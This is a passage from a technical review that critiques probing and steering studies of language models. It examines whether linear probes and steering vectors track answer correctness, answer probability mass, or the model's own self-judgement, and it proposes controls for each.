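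The activations do seem to contain something the text classifier misses. On cities and birth years, the probe scored 0.06 to 0.22 higher than the text classifier for all six models. On a dataset of simple facts, Seo and colleagues found that a probe reached 0.89 and the text encoder 0.83. When the test questions came from subjects absent from training, the probe fell to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58, which widened the gap between them.

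Yu and colleagues trained and tested each concentration probe within one benchmark and compared it only with guessing. A probe could learn from the wording alone that a question invites a yes or no, and such questions have a higher minimum concentration. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, the same pattern appeared in a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, where even probes on early layers had very high AUCs. The formal hypothesis could still hold, since it requires only that some direction orders questions by concentration. But the results in the table are much weaker evidence that the model represents its own concentration, because nobody knows how well a classifier could order the questions from their text alone.

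### Mass after the answer

The tests of answer mass compare answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. Yu and colleagues trained each probe on pairs of answers to predict which one had more mass, measured from the option letters. Pairwise probes commonly score a pair as w·(h_A − h_B) with no offset, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does for a related task. Swapping the answers then flips the sign of the score, so the probe can't be biased toward the first answer.

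The probes were trained on answer pairs with a low, medium or high mass gap, usually 100 pairs, each from a different question. The wrong-only probe was trained on 100 pairs, each made up of the wrong answer with the most mass and the wrong answer with the least. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each probe scored the correct answer highest. The baseline, mean log-probability, picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability given the question.

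| Test set and model | Mean log-prob. | Low gap | Medium gap | High gap | Wrong-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| ARC, Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 59.8 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| ARC, Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 42.8 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| ARC, Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 48.4 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 61.3 |
| SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-14B | 51.7 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 56.7 |
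| SafetyBench, Gemma-3-4B | 45.0 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| SafetyBench, Gemma-3-12B | 51.7 | 43.0 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 66.7 |

The wrong-only probe was trained only on comparisons between wrong answers, yet it picked the right answer on 78% of ARC-Challenge questions for Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing gives 25%, and the high-gap probe scored 1.4 points higher. On SafetyBench the effect is smaller, but the wrong-only probe still beats the baseline for all four models. Training therefore does not need to contrast correct and incorrect answers to find a direction that selects correct ones.

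Accuracy generally rises with the gap between the training answers, as the hypothesis predicts, but possible label errors weaken this evidence. The measured order is least reliable for close pairs, so the low-gap probes probably learned from more wrong labels, which would lower their accuracy whatever the activations represent.

The text-likelihood baseline is also easy to beat. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 other models on ARC-Challenge without worked examples. The models averaged 77.8% when they chose an option letter, but only 41.5% when the researchers ranked the answer texts by likelihood, partly because a question such as "Which of these is renewable?" makes little sense without its options. Yu and colleagues train their probes on a ranking derived from option letters and compare them with a ranking by text likelihood, so much of the probes'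 lead may be the usual gap between the two formats. The lead does show that the probes don't simply measure the likelihood the model assigns to the wording of each answer.

### What the wrong-only probe detects

Ordering accuracy over all pairs of answers helps rule out a direction that represents only correctness as the explanation for these results. A four-option question has six pairs, three with the correct answer and three with two wrong ones. A probe that scored the correct answer highest every time but scored wrong answers at random would order at most all of the first three pairs and, on average, half of the other three correctly, for at most 75% overall. On ARC-Challenge, the high-gap and wrong-only probes ordered 80% to 83% of pairs by mass. Even if they made no mistakes on pairs with the correct answer, they must have ordered at least about 60% of the pairs of wrong answers correctly,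 so they detect some difference among wrong answers that correlates with mass.

That difference could be plausibility. Wrong options vary in how well they fit the topic, how much they sound like textbook answers and how close they are to the truth. All three probably affect their mass, and the correct option usually does well on each. Villuri and colleagues measured how well a probe can do using plausibility alone. Their models judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises, and a probe on Qwen3-0.6B separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.962. When they removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817. On conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without. Removing the questions from the ARC-Challenge prompts would be an equivalent control and would show how much of the 78% depends on the question.

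Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used labels meant to keep probes from relying on cues such as an answer's length or style. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to predict whether that word was accurate. In a balanced set, correct and incorrect answers each come with both words equally often, so length or style alone can't predict the label. The best linear probes still reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71, and non-linear ones reached 0.69 to 0.76.

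However, the design doesn't rule out that a probe is tracking the model's credence. A probe could pass by checking whether "True" follows an answer the model favours or "False" follows one it doesn't. A non-linear probe could combine the added word with the answer's length in the same way, which may account for some of its lead.

A probe that tracks plausibility may not be much of a problem for Yu and colleagues. If an answer's plausibility to the model, given the question, determines the answer's mass, then a direction for plausibility is close to a direction for credence. The wrong-only experiment is good evidence that such a direction exists and is enough to do well on a benchmark. It doesn't show that a probe trained on correctness labels finds the same direction, since two directions can have similar accuracy and disagree on exactly the questions the model gets wrong.

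### How accurate the mass ranking is

The natural comparison for a probe that follows mass is how often the answer with the most mass is correct, but Yu and colleagues don't report this. A rough substitute is the models' ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports ARC-Challenge scores of about 88% and 91% for the instruction-tuned versions of the two Qwen models, and about 75% and 88% for the two Gemma models. The high-gap probes reached 79% and 82% on the Qwen models, and 73% and 87% on the Gemma models. These accuracies are up to about 10 points below the models' own, as one would expect if the probes follow mass with some errors. The comparison is approximate because the base models may score differently from their tuned versions.

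The same totals could also come from a very different probe. If the mass ranking is right on 88% of the 1,165 test questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a wrong answer has the most mass on about 140 of them. The high-gap probe picked the correct answer on about 925 questions, which could include all of those 140 or none of them. The probe would be reading something much closer to correctness in the first case and mass in the second. Splitting the probe's accuracy by whether the answer with the most mass is correct would distinguish the two without training any new probes.

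### Aligned and conflict training

In their most direct test, Yu and colleagues changed the training pairs but kept the labeling the same. They trained correctness probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, always with the correct answer as the positive case. They trained the aligned probe on the pairs in which the correct answer led by the most mass, and the conflict probe on the pairs in which it trailed by the most. A probe that learns what correct answers have in common should be similar for both sets.

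On ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench, the aligned probe scored above the mean log-probability baseline and the conflict probe scored below it in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Yu and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the concept predictions. The composition of the training set clearly has a large effect, but a probe can fall below the baseline without its direction having reversed. On ARC-Challenge, the baseline is 50% to 65% and guessing gives 25%, so a conflict probe with 40% accuracy would fall below the baseline and still choose correct answers more often than chance.

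The low-gap probes show that a probe can fall below the baseline even when its training labels don't conflict with answer mass. These probes were trained to rank answers by mass, without correctness labels, and a weak training signal was enough to put five of the eight below the baseline.

A simple model shows what a real reversal would look like. Suppose that the activation difference between the correct answer T and the wrong answer O is

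h̄(T) − h̄(O) = g·u + c·t

where g is the log-mass contrast, u is a direction for mass, t is a direction for correctness at right angles to it, and c is the strength of the correctness signal. Both directions have length 1. Let the training pairs have an average contrast of G in the aligned set and −G in the conflict set. Averaging the differences gives the two probes

w_aligned = G·u + c·t
w_conflict = −G·u + c·t

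On a test pair with contrast g, T's score minus O's score is Gg + c² under the aligned probe and −Gg + c² under the conflict probe.

If there is no correctness signal, c is 0, and the conflict probe picks T only when the model favours O. The probe's accuracy would then be 12% on two-option questions that the model answers correctly 88% of the time. If c is greater than 0, the probe also picks T on aligned pairs whose contrast is below c²/G. With G = 2 and c = 1, that limit is 0.5, which corresponds to masses of about 0.62 and 0.38. Accuracy well below chance would therefore be strong evidence that mass dominates. A probe with accuracy between chance and the baseline could contain any mixture of the two signals.

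### The same test with written reasoning

Yu and colleagues ran another version on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller instruction-tuned model. They sampled 128 solutions with written reasoning per question and recorded the activation at the final number in layer 24 of 36. Each probe then scored all 128 solutions to each of 188 new questions, and its choice was the answer from the solution it scored highest. The aligned probe was right on 78.7% of questions (148) and the conflict probe on 70.7% (133). The difference would be about 1.8 standard errors if the samples were independent, but both probes answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty depends on how often they disagreed, which can't be calculated from the two percentages.

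The conflict probe still chooses correctly on 71% of questions, so it is probably not a fully reversed mass probe. A reversed mass probe would give its highest scores to the rarest answers. On a question that the model nearly always gets right, one stray wrong answer among the 128 solutions would be enough to make it choose wrongly. It could reach 71% only if many test questions had no wrong answers at all. More likely, training on conflict pairs weakened the probe or mixed two signals.

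The 70.7% may not be impressive either. A solution picked at random would be correct as often as the model's solutions are on average, which may well be around 70% of the time. Without that average, or the accuracy of a majority vote, one can't tell whether the conflict probe does better than a random pick.

On GSM8K, aligned training gave higher accuracy than conflict training for all four base models. The conflict probe fell below the baseline for three of them, but both probes beat the baseline for Gemma-3-4B.

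### Whether conflict questions are simply harder

The two training sets may differ in more than the sign of the mass gap, because the model may not have learned the answers to the conflict questions. Its activations would then contain little information about which answer is correct, and a correctness direction would be hard to learn from them even if a good one exists. This could explain why conflict training weakens probes. It can't easily explain accuracy below chance, because uninformative examples lower a probe's accuracy only to chance.

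Errors in the answer key could distort the results of these experiments. When a good model strongly disagrees with the key, the key is sometimes wrong, and choosing the pairs with the most negative mass gaps selects for these cases. Suppose that 2% of the keys in a pool of 1,000 questions are wrong. If the model confidently gives the true answer to all 20 of those questions, they could make up a fifth of the 100 most extreme conflict pairs. The labels on those pairs would be reversed, which would push even a genuine correctness probe in the wrong direction.

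In the GSM8K experiment's aligned pairs, the correct answer appeared in 108 of the 128 solutions on average and the wrong one in a single solution. In the conflict pairs, the averages were 26 correct and 102 wrong, which add up to 128, so these questions had only two answers each. The aligned probe therefore compared the model's usual answer with one it gave only once, while the conflict probe compared two answers it gave repeatedly. The two kinds of wrong solution may look different at the final number for reasons unrelated to answer mass. A fairer comparison would use aligned pairs with the conflict counts reversed, about 102 correct solutions and 26 wrong ones.

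### Whether late layers merely expose the coming output

The last objection is that probes may find mass only because the model is about to turn it into output. In the final layer, the logit of each token is a dot product between the activation (after a rescaling step) and a fixed vector for that token. If the model is about to choose between the letters A and B, then

log[m(A)/m(B)] = (u_A − u_B)·h

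where u_A and u_B are the vectors for the two letters. A linear direction for the mass contrast exists here by construction, and finding it would say nothing new about the model.

Villuri and colleagues showed that a model's answer logits can account for much of a probe's success. They asked Qwen3 models whether conclusions were valid, with yes or no as the answer. The smallest model said yes to all 1,200 cases, half of them invalid, but the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on its activations reached 0.964, so much of what looks like unexpressed knowledge was already in the logits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.980 for the logits and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added almost nothing.

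The mass probes avoid the trivial case of only reading the model's next-token prediction. They read the last token of an answer that is already in the text, with no list of options, and the next token is more likely to be a line break than a choice between answers. The concentration probes are more likely to have this problem because they read the position from which the model starts its answer. If an answer is only a word or two long, the spread of probability over its first token is already close to the spread over answers. On GSM8K, the first token usually begins a line of working and gives little information about the final number, but the rank correlations were still at least 0.68 for every model, which suggests that the concentration probes aren't just reading the next-token prediction.

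Comparing layers would help, since a signal that appears only near the output is more likely to be the output itself, but Yu and colleagues don't state which layer they used for the concentration and mass-gap probes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their direction reached nearly its full accuracy around the middle of each model, and Bhandari and colleagues' probes peaked there too. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that later layers were best for short answers, while intermediate layers were often best for full sentences. Even a signal in the middle layers could be credence that the model has already worked out, so its depth can't establish whether it represents correctness.

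## Steering experiments with a fixed vector

The probing results can't show whether steering also depends on answer mass. To test this, Yu and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B on BBQ and SafetyBench with one fixed vector per dataset, built to push the model toward correct answers. On questions the model initially got wrong, the vector pushed it toward the same wrong answer.

### Building and applying the vector

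The vector v is the average difference between the activations at the last tokens of the correct answer T and the wrong answer O, with each answer written after its question. The average covers 100 questions for BBQ and 300 for SafetyBench. All of these questions were aligned, so v could represent either correctness or greater mass.

The test set had 100 aligned and 100 conflict questions for BBQ, and 300 of each for SafetyBench. The researchers added αv after layer 19 for BBQ and layer 16 for SafetyBench, from the end of "Answer:" through every position where the model predicts part of the answer. The strength α ranged from 0 to 0.10, so the largest vector added was a tenth of the average difference between a correct and a wrong answer.

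Each answer's score is its length-normalised log-probability, as in the probing baseline. The response to steering is the change in this score.

### The reversal on conflict questions

The correct answer had the larger response on aligned questions, and the wrong answer did on conflict questions. This pattern appeared in both datasets, but Yu and colleagues show it only as curves, without numerical effect sizes.

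*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering as raising the odds of an output that reflects a concept. On that account, steering with a vector for correctness would make T gain more on conflict questions too, so the reversal is good evidence that this vector mainly does something else.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the model has no direction for correctness. In the simple model used for the probes, the steering vector is G·u + c·t, and a large mass component G·u can hide a real correctness component c·t. A source set with equal numbers of aligned and conflict pairs, and gaps of the same size, would cancel G and leave c·t. Steering with that vector would be a much better test of whether a correctness direction exists, but Yu and colleagues report steering results only for vectors from aligned questions.

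*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* independently supports this with a different method. In its experiments, three models checked arithmetic, and a search identified a small set of directions that controlled their verdicts. Intervening on these directions could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. But on new examples, a probe trained on the same directions to detect the true answer did no better than chance, while one trained to detect the model's own verdict was perfectly accurate. Correcting a model's mistakes is therefore not strong evidence that the directions encode arithmetic truth, since an intervention can do this by changing what the model is about to say, without using any representation of what is true.

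### Larger gains and changed answers

A larger response for the wrong answer doesn't mean that steering turned a correct answer into a wrong one, because the model already preferred the wrong answer on those questions. The steering claim, if exactly true, also rules out any change in the order of the answers. Yu and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so the experiment can't show whether the vector makes the model less accurate.

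Their score also differs from answer mass. They sort questions by the probability mass on the option letters, but measure the response as the change in log-probability of the option text, averaged over its tokens. Suppose a two-token answer gains 0.12 per token and a six-token answer gains 0.10. The short answer has the larger response, but its total probability grows by a factor of only 1.27, compared with 1.82 for the long one. This probably matters little for BBQ, where the two people usually have names or descriptions of similar length, and more for SafetyBench.

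A simpler explanation for the reversal is that the vector sharpens the model's output in general, as a lower temperature does. This would produce the reversal even if the vector had nothing to do with answers in particular.

In any case, the effect of v must depend somehow on the model's existing preference, because v is the same for every question and can't specify which answer is ahead. Suppose the model answers with a single letter and the later layers respond linearly. Adding v would then shift the logit of "A" by the same amount in every question, and likewise for "B". Averaged over all orderings of the options, each answer would receive the same shift, so neither would gain on the other. The heavier answer's advantage must therefore come from non-linear processing in the later layers, and a sharper output distribution is perhaps the simplest result such processing could have.

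*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which uses a different steering method, found that moderate steering lowered the entropy of the model's output. Stronger steering lowered it further, but performance levelled off or got worse, probably because the distribution had been "sharpened rather than semantically corrected". Adding Yu and colleagues' vector v while the model reads unrelated text would show whether v also lowers entropy in general. If it did, v would be closer to a general confidence setting than to a direction for the mass of a particular answer.

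Sharpening might also explain Panickssery and colleagues' result with the corrigibility vector. Sharpening alone can't raise the probability of a corrigible answer above 0.5 if it started below that, so it could produce the average of 0.83 they measured only if the model already preferred the corrigible answer on at least 66% of the questions. Settling this would take results for individual questions rather than averages.

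### Random pushes and curvature

Steering with any vector can affect strong and weak preferences differently, so steering experiments need random vectors of the same length as a control. Yu and colleagues report no such control. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows why it matters. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset. When none of five further samples was correct, they called a model's wrong answer confident if at least four of the samples repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did.

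The table gives the rise in abstentions in percentage points. The random vector and the vector for "unknown" had the same effect on unrelated text.

| Model | Uncertain errors, "unknown" vector | Confident errors, "unknown" vector | Uncertain errors, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

The "unknown" vector clearly had more effect than a random one. But stronger random vectors also shifted uncertain errors far more than confident ones, so an effect that depends on the model's initial confidence isn't by itself evidence that the vector represents confidence. The reversal needs a similar check of whether a random vector also gives the heavier answer the larger response. A random vector may well do the opposite and flatten the distribution, which would strengthen Yu and colleagues' case.

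These experiments also directly measured whether answers changed. Among questions where the model's first answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, steering towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers in the three models. A random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute these corrections to small pushes on nearly tied answers. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, the percentages are very imprecise.

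Curvature is a rival explanation for why steering vectors sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, cite earlier work in which this happened on 30–50% of inputs. They looked for "sharp" directions, along which a small change to the vector can cause large and erratic changes in the output. These directions made up only 1–5% of a typical vector's squared length, but steering with that part alone pushed 53–100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer.

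Curvature explains why steering might fail unpredictably, and the answer-basin hypothesis predicts which questions it should fail on, so both could be true. But curvature is probably not the main cause of the reversal, because removing the sharp part barely changed the probability of the first token. Removing it helped in longer text, where the cleaned vector did better in all 25 comparisons. Repeating the BBQ and SafetyBench tests with a cleaned vector would directly test whether curvature is the main cause.

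### How the source questions shape the vector

Yu and colleagues also tested the hypothesis's predictions about the vector itself by changing the questions used to build it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench, they built one vector from 80 aligned pairs and another from 80 conflict pairs, always subtracting the wrong answer from the correct one. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto a plane.

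This is expected if mass dominates the vectors, but the projection may hide a correctness component. The researchers chose the plane by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In the simple model, switching from aligned to conflict pairs reverses G·u but doesn't change c·t, so standard PCA leaves c·t out. The two arrows would then look exactly opposite however large c was.

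The angle between the vectors in the full activation space would be more informative. Its cosine is

cos = (c² − G²) / (c² + G²)

With G = 2 and c = 1, the cosine is −0.6. A value close to −1 would mean the vectors have almost no shared correctness component. If correctness outweighed mass, the cosine would be positive. Random variation between pairs would pull the estimate towards 0, but with enough pairs, a researcher could learn a lot about what the vectors contain from this one number.

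Activation differences were also longer and pointed in more similar directions when the mass gap was larger. Yu and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-7B, using 300 questions per dataset. They listed both options, appended each letter in turn, and averaged over the two option orders to cancel the effect of the letter itself. They then split the questions by mass gap into three groups of 100 and compared the groups.

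The researchers measure coherence by dividing the length of the average difference by the average length of the differences. The result is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and about 0.1 for 100 differences of equal length in random directions. Long, coherent differences produce a long steering vector. This length explains most of the vector's stronger steering effect, because doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α. When the researchers gave the vectors equal lengths, much of the difference in steering strength disappeared.

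Braun had already found that coherence helps predict when steering works, with more reliable steering when the training differences pointed in similar directions. The study tested steering vectors for 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model. Braun suggests that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. Under the answer-basin hypothesis, steering could also fail because the model had no clear preference between the training answers.

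However, a model with a real correctness direction could also show longer and more coherent differences at larger mass gaps. Large gaps tend to occur on questions the model usually answers correctly, and its representation of the correct answer might be clearest on those questions too.

### Whether a vector follows letters or labels

A steering vector that seems to promote a judgement might promote only the letter attached to it, and so track neither the concept nor the answer's probability. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Their main dataset, NormBank, asks whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer.

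The vectors were built from activations recorded just before the answer, when A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The letters were then reassigned and the vectors left unchanged. Suppose a vector pushes from taboo towards expected, and the letter for "expected" has changed from C to A. Steering should make A more likely if the vector follows the label, and C more likely if it follows the letter.

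The table shows the vector's average effect in four instruction-tuned models, minus the effect of random vectors. Each score is the change in the difference between two log-probabilities.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the original label |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
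| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the original format, the vectors seem to control the judgement very well. When the letters are changed, most of the effect stays with the letters. A fuller version of the test also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the effect again followed the original letter or its counterpart, but in Qwen it followed the label more.

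Most of the push towards the original letter comes from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues identified directions that strongly affect the difference between the letters' logits. These directions contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the push, while the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. A vector built at the end of the scene, before the options appeared, had almost no effect on letters, but it also failed to promote the right label.

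*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that averaged activation differences steer well when the concept lines up with the model's output projection, the final step, which turns activations into token scores. Researchers who keep the vectors with the largest effect may therefore select the ones that act most directly on the output, which could explain why such vectors are common.

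The steering effect doesn't always follow the answer letters. On MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence implies another, the average effect followed the letters, again except in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the labels under all five new assignments of letters to labels. The layers and steering strengths also differed between these experiments, so it isn't clear whether the dataset caused the difference.

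The letter effect can't explain the reversal that Yu and colleagues found, because they built their vector from the text of the answers and scored the text too. But Gao and colleagues' results limit how far the steering claim extends. Under the original lettering, their vectors pushed towards the intended answer on every test pair. Each pair has one scene for each of two labels, so the model should often prefer different answers in the two scenes. A vector that strengthened whichever answer was ahead would then tend to push in opposite directions in the two scenes. Vectors built just before an answer therefore seem to behave differently from vectors built at its end.

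Steering can also affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. Gao and colleagues applied vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues to two Llama 2 Chat models and rated the written replies from 0 to 10. The refusal vector greatly increased the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusal in the replies (a change of −0.13 points). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made the replies 1.11 points more sycophantic. Yu and colleagues scored only fixed answers in their steering test, so the reversal might not appear when the model writes freely.

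*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a similar dependence on format for function vectors, which capture a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Function vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Other vectors, from largely different attention heads, were more stable across formats. A model may therefore have a general representation of a concept even if a steering vector for that concept depends on the format.

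### Comparing vectors with learned features

Researchers can also check whether a steering vector represents the concept it is named after by breaking it down into directions that have already been labelled. These directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. If the steering vector represents the concept, the direction labelled with that concept should be among its largest components.

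In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary entry for the concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors from analytical methods resembled some dictionary entries, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Gradient training produced the vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, and these were nearly at right angles to the entries for their concepts.

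Shukla's result supports Yu and colleagues' claim that successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents its concept, and extends it to many more concepts. It doesn't support their claim about answer mass, because Shukla didn't compare the vectors with answer mass. The test also depends on accurate labels for the dictionary entries. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that such a label may describe when a feature is active without describing what it does when used for steering. A missing match might therefore reflect a badly labelled feature.

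### The best directions for probing and for steering

The answer-basin hypothesis uses answer mass to explain both probing and steering, but the best direction for one needn't be the best for the other. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions that runs from a good probe to the plain difference of class means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ describes how much the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot among examples with the same label. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of μ₁ − μ₀.

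Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, and the variance within each class is 9 in the first and 1 in the second. At λ = 0, the probe weights the first dimension a ninth as much as the second, because the first is a noisier guide to the label. But a steering vector meant to imitate the difference between the classes should weight both equally, because the means differ equally in both.

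To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each one so that they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. In a further test across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The best truthfulness probes separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97, but a direction close to them had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

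For sentiment, the best probes at first steered about as well as the difference of means, largely because the probes and the steering vectors had been applied to different texts. With matched texts, the best directions for probing and steering still differed, and the extra benefit of directions between them shrank or vanished.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports a more extreme case, in which some function vectors steered the model successfully even though none of the decoders tested could recover the answer from the model's activations.

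Yu and colleagues read with trained probes but steer with averaged differences, so their two reversals may involve different directions. Both directions could depend on answer mass without being the same representation. Steering with the probes' own directions, while holding the side effect fixed, would show how closely the two are related.

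## Probes for correctness when the model's own judgement is wrong

In Yu and colleagues' conflict pairs, correctness disagrees with answer mass. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran a similar test with self-judgement in place of answer mass. Self-judgement is the model's response when asked afterwards whether its own answer is correct. When correctness and self-judgement disagreed, directions built from correctness labels mostly tracked self-judgement. Lu's paper appeared two months before Yu and colleagues' paper, and neither cites the other.

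### Four kinds of answer

The model answers a question and then receives a second message, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" A yes counts as endorsing the answer, and a no counts as rejecting it. Combining this reply with the answer key gives four cells: correct and endorsed, correct and rejected, wrong and endorsed, and wrong and rejected.

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
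| Wrong | C | D |

A probe that tracks correctness and one that tracks the model's own judgement will both rank correct answers the model endorses (A) above wrong answers it rejects (D). The correctness probe will rank correct answers the model rejects (B) above wrong answers it endorses (C), while the self-judgement probe will do the reverse. Comparing A with C would be less informative, because a pure self-judgement probe would score at chance, as would a probe that had failed.

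Lu recorded each activation at the last token of the answer, using text that ended there, so the activation can't contain the model's reply to the second message. If the activation predicts that reply, the relevant information was already present when the answer ended.

### How self-judgement enters a correctness contrast

Let o be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Lu models the activation, up to a constant, as

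x = o·r + s·j + o·s·k + noise

where the vector r goes with correctness, j with self-judgement, and k with the two agreeing. The four cell means are

μ_A = r + j + k
μ_B = r − j − k
μ_C = −r + j − k
μ_D = −r − j + k

To isolate self-judgement, Lu compares endorsed with rejected answers, once among the correct answers and once among the wrong ones, and averages the two differences. Swapping the roles of the two labels isolates correctness:

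w_J = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] = 2j
w_R = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] = 2r

The interaction k cancels in both. Adding the two directions gives

w_J + w_R = μ_A − μ_D

so the contrast between correct answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects is exactly the sum of the two. This holds even if the model of the activation is wrong, because μ_B and μ_C cancel in the sum.

How does the summed direction rank B and C? The average score of C minus that of B is

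(2r + 2j)·(2j − 2r) = 4(|j|² − |r|²)

The model's own judgement therefore affects the score more than correctness does whenever j is longer than r. If r has length 1, j has length 2, they are at right angles, and there is no interaction, the average scores are 10 for A, 6 for C, −6 for B and −10 for D. On a benchmark where the model's judgement is rarely wrong, this direction would look like an excellent correctness probe, even though it scores wrong but endorsed answers 12 points above correct but rejected ones. It also contains a real correctness signal, since correct answers score higher than wrong ones when the model's judgement is the same.

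Most researchers don't collect self-judgements and simply use the difference of means between all correct and all wrong answers. If the model endorses a share p of its correct answers and a share q of its wrong ones, the same algebra gives

2r + 2(p − q)j + 2(p + q − 1)k

An ordinary contrast between correct and wrong answers therefore also reflects the model's judgement of its own answers, in proportion to how good that judgement is. This effect disappears only if the model endorses correct and wrong answers equally often.

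### Which questions the test uses

Lu tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The maths set had 5,549 problems with numerical answers, after Lu removed those that a small model solved in all eight attempts. The film set had 17,856 records, each with a question about who played a certain character.

Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one correct and one wrong answer, Lu drew one of each and had the model judge both. Lu kept a pair only if the model's probability of "yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for each answer. This left 362 to 2,780 pairs per model and subject. OLMo was often unsure of its maths answers, so its maths sample shrank from 1,584 pairs to 362.

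The model answers these questions inconsistently but judges its answers confidently. Its judgements were right for only 55% to 75% of answers in the final samples, so conflicts were much more common than they might be elsewhere. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a less selected set of about 7,200 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of them correctly, and it endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About 17% of all its answers were therefore wrong but endorsed, and only about 1.5% were correct but rejected.

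Lu's comparison thus depends on one kind of answer, B, that can be rare in practice, although the other kind, C, is common.

### Transfer between maths and films

Lu built the directions on one subject and used them to rank the B and C answers in the other. The results are averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth, a range that was not chosen based on where the effect was largest. The first two AUC columns give the chance that a C answer outscores a B answer. The last column gives the chance of the reverse, which is the order expected if the scores track correctness.

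| Model and transfer | All correct minus all wrong: C above B | Self-judgement direction w_J: C above B | Correctness direction w_R: B above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films to maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films to maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
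| Qwen2.5-14B, films to maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B, maths to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
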